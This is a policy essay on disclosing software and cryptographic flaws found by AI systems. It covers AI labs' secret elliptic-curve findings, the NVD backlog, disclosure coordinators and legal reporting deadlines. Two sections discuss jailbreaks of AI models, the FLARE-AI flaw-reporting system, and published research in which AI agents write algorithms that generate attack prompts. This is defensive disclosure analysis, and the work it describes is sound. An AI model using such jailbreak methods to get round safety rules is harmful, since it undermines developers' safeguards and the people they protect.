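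The name of the algorithm stayed secret for about two days. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, that Anthropic had known of it since at least October, and that OpenAI replicated it in November. An attentive reader could already have guessed the algorithm from Chrome's plan to stop trusting one common type of elliptic-curve key, used to vouch for websites, on 15 March 2027. A public deadline for abandoning a cipher shows attackers which cipher to target, much as a patch shows them the flaw it fixes.

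The companies say their researchers worked separately. If OpenAI found the weakness without knowing of Anthropic's result, two discoveries within a month or two suggest that others will follow soon. If it knew where to look, its discovery is weaker evidence that others will find the weakness on their own, but it supports Gidney's warning about hints.

For a rough estimate of what secrecy can achieve, suppose the world replaces a weak cipher at a steady pace over three years. If other people find the attack at the illustrative rate of 20% a month, the secret lasts four and a half months on average, by which time only an eighth of the affected systems have been replaced. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the secret has an 84% chance of lasting the full three years. At the faster rate, secrecy mainly helps the organisations that move first, so the organisations whose failure would hurt the most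 people should go first. These may include the finders' own, but they also include hospitals and payment networks, which have had to plan without knowing what an attack would cost.

Secrecy also encourages rumours. In the second half of November, people falsely claimed on social media that an AI model had broken RSA, another widely used encryption method. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that on 30 November Anthropic published four papers on a different subject, lattices. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards everyone is supposed to move to, but the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the standards' security. Anthropic was clearly right to publish these openly, because organisations about to spend years moving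 to a standard need to know how strong it is.

| Finding in 2026 | Who is at risk | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | Nobody, since it was only a candidate | Method, code for the smallest size | Code for larger sizes |
| Attack on seven-round AES | Nobody | Method, code, the model's reasoning | Little |
| Google's quantum circuits | Users of elliptic curves, once quantum computers are large enough | Cost and a proof | The circuits |
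| Quantum attack on lattice standards | Nobody at present | Full papers | Little |
| Weaknesses announced in December | Users of cryptography in use today | Their existence | Method, algorithms, cost |

The finders could publish more about the December findings without revealing the method. Someone who can break a signature scheme can sign a message with a key that somebody else has chosen, and anyone can check the signature. Saarinen did something similar with AI-assisted attacks on public challenges for McEliece, another encryption scheme, and posted the recovered secret keys as evidence. This kind of demonstration is simpler than Google's proof and has no complicated checking program to forge. However, it works only if the attack takes little enough computation to run, and attackers would learn that it does.

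### Flaws in AI models

Someone who finds a way around an AI model's safety rules (a jailbreak) often has several vendors to tell, because a method that works on one company's model may work on others. A company can train its model to refuse the examples in a report, but a small variation may still get past the new training. A company that runs the model on its own servers can at least update it for everyone at once. If the company has released the model for download, it can publish a better version but can't recall the copies people already have.

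*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers often didn't know where to report such flaws, and some posted them on social media instead. It compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Four companies' forms accepted only flaws in their own models. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, so someone reporting a flaw in four companies' models might have to describe it in four different ways.

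*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers, had called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than traditional security bugs, and a shared way to distribute reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build this. It defines a flaw as any condition that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

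After the reporter answers a few questions about the kind of problem, the form shows only the fields that matter for it. Six of the 17 to 30 fields are required. Developers told the team that they need the exact version of the model and how the reporter reached it, since the same model may behave differently on a company's website and inside another company's product. They also want the reporter's location, because laws differ. The system turns the answers into a report that software can read. The reporter can download the report and send it personally, or have the system send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

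The researchers designed the form with advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That makes developers more likely to use the reports, but it doesn't settle when the reporter may publish. Suppose a flaw affects five developers, and each independently has a 75% chance of dealing with it within 90 days, as in the earlier example with 1,000 flaws. All five meet that deadline only about a quarter of the time. With a 30-day deadline, they do so less than 1% of the time. A reporter who waits for the slowest developer to fix the flaw may wait forever, since some flaws have no complete fix. It would make more sense to set one date for everyone and ask each developer to reduce the danger by then, for example by watching for attempts to use the method.

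Sending every report to every developer also multiplies the work of checking them. If an AI system finds 1,000 prompts that get around safety rules and sends each one to ten developers, the developers have 10,000 reports to check between them, most of them variations on a few methods. One report per method, with examples and a measured success rate, would be more useful. The success rate matters because a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply with it on the next, so a single example is poor evidence of how serious the flaw is.

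### When an AI agent writes the attack algorithm

A program that generates attack prompts is more dangerous to publish than a list of them, because it still works after developers have blocked the list. Researchers have mostly published such programs anyway. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues released code for generating prompts that worked on several companies' models, after first telling the companies. In *Claudini* (2026), Alexander Panfilov and colleagues had an AI agent develop new algorithms for generating attack prompts, and released all of them with the code for testing them.

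There is a reasonable case for publishing these attacks. Developers and outside researchers need strong attacks to test whether a defence works, and a defence that stops only last year's attacks gives false confidence. Anyone with a capable agent could also repeat the search. But if people have already downloaded a model, warning its developer before publication achieves little, because the developer can't change those copies. Publication also gives the attacks to people who would never have set up an agent to find them.

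The HAWK code works only on a version that nobody was meant to use. As a similar compromise, researchers could release code that runs against small or outdated models, and give the full version to developers and others who test defences. This would protect users less than it did with HAWK, because the attack on HAWK takes too much computation to threaten larger versions, whereas an attack on a small AI model may also work on a large one with little extra effort.

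Researchers also publish tests that measure how well AI models find attacks. CryptanalysisBench, by academics and Anthropic staff, contains 191 tasks based on ciphers and similar schemes. Models found practical attacks on full-strength versions of two schemes, SpoC and KINDI, neither of which had become a standard. A similar test built from ciphers in current use would need more care, because each success would be a new attack on equipment that relies on them.

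### Are patches really cheap?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that whether publication does more good than harm depends on factors including whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, how easily they can use it, and whether defenders can turn the knowledge into a solution and spread it. They thought software security was unusually favourable to openness because a vendor can usually write a patch and send it to users easily. They warned AI researchers against copying that field's openness, since many harmful uses of AI exploit people or institutions, which a software patch cannot fix.

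Shevlane and Dafoe's description of software fits Chrome or Firefox well. It fits volunteer projects much less well, since maintainers have patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Patches can also be slow to reach users, as when Linux fixes took months to reach Pixel phones. Copying a patch takes almost no effort, but the work of writing, testing and installing patches grows with the number of flaws. Software therefore loses part of the advantage Shevlane and Dafoe described when an AI system reports flaws in bulk.

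AI tools make attackers more likely to find an attack method themselves, so withholding it prevents less harm. For an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, full publication works badly because replacing the cryptography is very expensive, and long secrecy works badly because others may find the attack. This is a reason to start replacing ciphers before anyone has broken them.

HAWK had no easy patch either, but openness was plainly the right choice. That choice depended on how hard it would be to protect the people who relied on HAWK, and nobody did. AI models that run on a company's servers are harder to fit into this argument. The company can distribute a change to all its users within hours, faster than almost any software vendor, but it often has no complete fix to distribute.

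## Coordinators, vulnerability databases and the law

A finder who gets no reply from a maintainer can hand the case to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Once a flaw is public, everyone else can learn what to patch from a few shared databases. Small teams run these services and are under strain from the growing number of flaws. Governments also want to hear about flaws early, and their laws set time limits for reporting them that don't depend on the finder's deadline.

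### Coordinators with more cases than analysts

Coordinating a case takes a lot of manual work. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes the routine at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. An analyst searches CVE records, old cases and publications to check that the flaw is new, then opens a case and puts the finder in touch with the vendor. The vendor has to confirm the claim, and if necessary a laboratory assesses how much damage the flaw could do.

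Anthropic alone could give coordinators a large caseload. By 2 November 2026, maintainers had not answered 1,452 of its reports, or 29%. At that rate and the summer's pace of reporting, there would be about six more unanswered reports every day. Some of these maintainers will answer late, but from January 2027 Anthropic aims to call in a coordinator after only 15 days. If CERT/CC then allows its usual 45 days from its own first message, it will plan to publish on day 60, while Anthropic's deadline for a severe flaw is day 30.

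The disclosure specialist Katie Moussouris says CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts to handle a large government programme for AI-found flaws. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) adds that reports could wait weeks or months for an analyst. Better software will help a little. On 17 September, CISA began taking reports through VINCE-NT, a platform it manages itself, instead of CERT/CC's VINCE. The changes include better triage, simpler publication of advisories and more support for cases with several vendors, according to Poireault's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). But when nobody responds to a report, the hardest part is getting an answer, and a coordinator has no power to force one.

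The private mailing list linux-distros warns Linux distributions of a flaw shortly before it becomes public, under an embargo of at most 14 days. Its members have to agree on a publication date for each flaw, which gets harder as the number of flaws grows. The kernel's rule for AI-found bugs now mostly bypasses the list.

A shared schedule would make large numbers of reports easier to handle. If the distributions all released fixes every two weeks, as Canonical plans to do for Ubuntu's kernels, finders could aim for the next date instead of negotiating one each time. No flaw would wait longer than the list already allows, but a single leak could expose a whole batch of flaws.

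### Records that nobody analyses

A CVE record gives a flaw an identifier but often contains few details about it. NIST has long added missing details, including a severity score and a list of affected products, in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Companies use that list to match records automatically with the software they run.

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every record in its National Vulnerability Database. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It had analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that began in early 2024. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

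NIST now gives priority to flaws that are listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities or that affect either software the federal government uses or "critical software". Critical software includes programs that run with high privileges or control access to data (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST still lists all other flaws but doesn't schedule them for analysis, and it has also marked its backlog from before March 2026 as unscheduled. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record.

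The surge since April has made this look unavoidable. At its 2025 pace, NIST could analyse about 3,500 records a month. That would have covered four fifths of the records added in January 2026, but only a fifth of those added in October.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the issuer of a record supplies one. Users need that independent score more than before, because vendors now write far more of the records about their own products and have a reason to rate their own flaws as mild.

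Copy Fail shows how easily a serious flaw can be overlooked. Its record was one of 168 published on the same day in April. An administrator who spent five minutes reading each one would have needed 14 hours. NIST's criteria wouldn't have helped much, because two of the three depend on which program has the flaw, not on how dangerous the flaw is. The kernel runs with the highest privileges, so even its most trivial flaws count as flaws in critical software. CISA's catalogue singles out dangerous flaws, but only after attackers have used them.

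Finders can also make records harder to use. A few weeks after Anthropic opened its public ledger, Garrity noticed that the ledger gave CVE identifiers for only 14 of the flaws it had revealed, although every one of those flaws had an identifier. Without it, a company can't easily match an entry to its own scanner results.

CVE identifiers depend on a single government contract. The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE Program for CISA, which extended the contract at the last minute in April 2025. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. That would make the programme less fragile, but wouldn't by itself pay for more analysts.

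### One flaw, several vendors

When someone finds a flaw in an image library that a browser and two brands of phone contain, five parties have to keep it secret and agree on when to publish: the finder, the library's maintainer, the browser's developer and the two phone makers. Changing the date takes one proposal and four replies, so changing it once for each of 1,000 such flaws takes 5,000 messages.

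Vultron, a protocol that Allen Householder of CERT/CC published in 2022, sets out rules for these exchanges. It tracks each party's progress with the report, from receiving it and judging whether it is valid to accepting or deferring the work and closing the case. It also tracks the parties' shared embargo, which can be proposed, active, under revision or over, and the six events that CERT/CC uses to judge disclosure, such as a fix becoming ready or attacks beginning. When any of these changes, the parties send each other standard messages.

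Suppose the finder wants a 90-day embargo and the maintainer normally accepts 45 days. Under Vultron, the 45-day embargo takes effect at once and the 90-day embargo becomes a proposed revision, so the parties have an agreement while they negotiate. The browser and phone makers should accept the embargo before they see the report. If a phone maker later asks for more time, the old date stands until the others agree to a new one. If somebody publishes an exploit, the embargo ends for everyone.

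Software could handle much of this. It could check for duplicates, deliver reports, accept dates within limits each party has set, watch public code for leaks and draft the CVE record. FLARE-AI, the reporting system for flaws in AI models, already sends one machine-readable report to several recipients. A shared format would save finders a lot of typing, since CERT/CC's form has 13 required fields and CISA's has at least 18, according to Longpre and colleagues. They also found that AI researchers rarely knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC, so it would help if the system suggested where to send a report.

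People would still have to decide whether to trust a stranger who claims to ship the library. They should also check any apparent leak before ending an embargo, because an attacker could post a fake exploit to force publication. Even if software settled 1,000 publication dates in a minute, maintainers would have no more time to write fixes.

### Legal deadlines

Vultron lets the parties choose who learns of a flaw, but the law sometimes requires them to report it. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer has 24 hours after learning of the exploitation to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice on the general nature of the flaw and any protective measures. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to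 a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Most of the Act's other duties begin in December 2027.

Only real attacks trigger this duty, so a surge in discoveries doesn't automatically cause a surge in reports. OpenAI's 948 kernel exploits would not have required any reports, since nobody had used them against a victim. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted fewer than three newly exploited flaws a day worldwide. Several manufacturers may have to report the same flaw, but governments can probably handle the resulting number of reports.

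China's vulnerability disclosure rules, in force since 1 September 2021, require a vendor to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A Chinese company that used AI to find 1,000 flaws in its own products would have to report each one. Researchers may not publish details of a flaw before the vendor has a fix, unless they agree with the vendor that early publication is necessary and report this to the authorities first. They also may not publish tools made for exploiting flaws, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor.

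In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told it about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool that a huge number of programs use. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation in November.

The United States relies on voluntary reports. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as the order is titled, required the Treasury to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities within 30 days. The clearinghouse, which opened in July under the name Gold Eagle, is meant to reduce duplicate scanning, confirm flaws and set priorities for fixing them.

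| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Learning that attackers are using the flaw | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or workaround |
| China's 2021 rules | Vendors | Learning of the flaw | 2 days |
| US order of June 2026 | Nobody | – | – |

European law complicates a finder's deadline but doesn't conflict with it. Suppose a finder tells a phone maker at noon on Monday that attackers are using the flaw in the image library, and sets the seven-day deadline that Google and Anthropic use in such cases. The phone maker must alert the authorities by noon on Tuesday and send them a fuller notice by noon on Thursday. The Act still lets the finder publish the next Monday, but officials the finder didn't choose to tell will learn of the flaw during the embargo.

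Chinese law generally prevents a researcher in China from following Project Zero's rule of publishing on a fixed day whether or not a fix exists, or from asking CERT/CC for help with an unpublished flaw. A finder elsewhere faces a dilemma if one of the phone makers is Chinese. If the finder tells that company at the start of a 90-day embargo, the ministry should know by day 2, up to 88 days before the public. If the finder leaves the company out, its customers will have no update when everyone else publishes. A 30-day deadline would cut the ministry's lead to 28 days, which is one more argument for shorter deadlines.

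### Flaws that governments keep

A government that learns of a flaw early can warn people about it, or use it to break into other people's computers. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that China's rules on reporting flaws had probably contributed to an increase in attacks by Chinese state groups using previously unknown flaws. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council that the ministry that receives the reports passed them on to other bodies, including one linked to China's main civilian intelligence agency. This shows that spies could get the reports, but the evidence that they used them is mostly the timing of the attacks.

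Dozens of security experts raised a similar worry about the EU's draft law in a 2023 open letter, warning that it would give many governments a running list of unpatched flaws. The main reply is that the law covers only flaws that attackers are already using. The notices also don't have to contain enough detail to build an exploit, and in exceptional cases a national team can delay sharing a report with other countries. These limits make the European reports much less useful for spying than the Chinese ones, though a flaw that only one attacker knows about could still be valuable to another.

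The US government decides which flaws to keep secret through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter from November 2017, an agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it to a board of officials from intelligence, defence and civilian agencies. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful the flaw is for spying or police work. The board is supposed to favour telling the vendor. If it decides to keep a flaw secret, it reconsiders every year.

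The charter exempts flaws that come from security researchers and are meant for quick disclosure, so an ordinary report to CERT/CC shouldn't end up in the government's stock of flaws. How the government will treat reports to Gold Eagle is less clear. The executive order has the Treasury consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. The order sets no limit on how agencies may use the flaws they receive.

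AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because the government can safely exploit a secret flaw only while nobody else finds it. A flaw has a 94% chance of still being secret at its first annual review at RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, but only a 7% chance at the illustrative rate of 20% a month. At that higher rate, a yearly review would come far too late. The board would also struggle with the number of flaws to review. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws through this process in fiscal year 2023, and OpenAI found 24 times as many in a single search of the kernel.

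AI also makes intelligence agencies less dependent on flaws that other people report. An agency with a strong model can find kernel flaws itself for about $1,300 each, if its costs are like OpenAI's. A government would therefore give up little by promising never to exploit flaws that companies report to it for defence, and the promise would give companies more reason to report them.

### Proposals for reform

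Several proposals would help people decide which flaws to fix first. Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) suggests that records should show whether an AI system has managed to exploit a flaw, whether attackers could combine it with others, and how to tell if they can reach the faulty code. Rapid7 sells security products that use this kind of data, but the gap it describes is real. A note that the finders had a working exploit would have made Copy Fail stand out among that day's 168 records. Such notes will become less useful as exploits get easier to produce, because OpenAI's kernel search alone would add 948 of them. Information about whether attackers can reach the code should stay useful for longer, since it lets a company set aside flaws in code that its systems never run.

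*NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked in August for ideas on adapting its vulnerability database to AI-powered research. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that the whole CVE system needs structural change. More analysis of vulnerabilities would help users decide which patches to install first, but it would do little for a maintainer who has no time to write them.

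Gold Eagle is meant to reduce the load by removing duplicates and checking reports before they reach maintainers. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that this could be valuable if the government does it well, but that coordinating searches "only works on the people inside the tent". Most finders will keep writing directly to maintainers. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks the worry about false reports is already somewhat out of date, which fits curl's experience in 2026. Industry has also set up at least three coordination projects, so the various coordinators will need to work with each other.

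Companies may hesitate to join Gold Eagle without legal protection. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, cites a 2015 law that shields companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about threats. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A senior official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

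A central store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target, as both Moussouris and FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026) warn. Suppose 1,000 projects hold five unpatched flaws each, and each project has a 1% chance of a break-in every year. Attackers would steal about 50 flaws a year. A central store with the same 1% risk would also lose 50 a year on average, but a single break-in would expose all 5,000. The projects would still have their own copies, so the store would add to the existing risk. FDD recommends strict access controls and constant monitoring. Gold Eagle could also delete the technical details once a maintainer has them.

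The government can probably help most after a fix exists. It knows which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting, so it can tell a power company which patches to install first and how to protect equipment it can't patch. Giving this advice is a better use of a small staff than trying to check every report.

Melissa Hathaway's proposals address volume most directly because they aim to get more flaws fixed. In the abstract that Schneier reposted, Hathaway calls for faster repairs, coordinated large-scale patching and sustained investment in automated repair. Hathaway also describes disclosure as a joint task for governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations in several countries. Coordination mainly improves the order in which flaws are fixed, while automated repair could increase the number that maintainers fix each week, provided they have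 time to review the patches.

Hathaway may have overestimated how much time defenders have. A reader of Schneier's blog objected in June that Hathaway's article gave defenders 12 to 24 months before malicious users of AI found the flaws, but didn't explain where that estimate came from. The open model GLM 5.3, which can write browser exploits, came out about two months later.

The executive order, by contrast, directs officials to look for grant money for people developing AI systems that detect vulnerabilities. Those systems would add to the supply of findings. The same money would do more good if it paid maintainers to review patches and release fixes.
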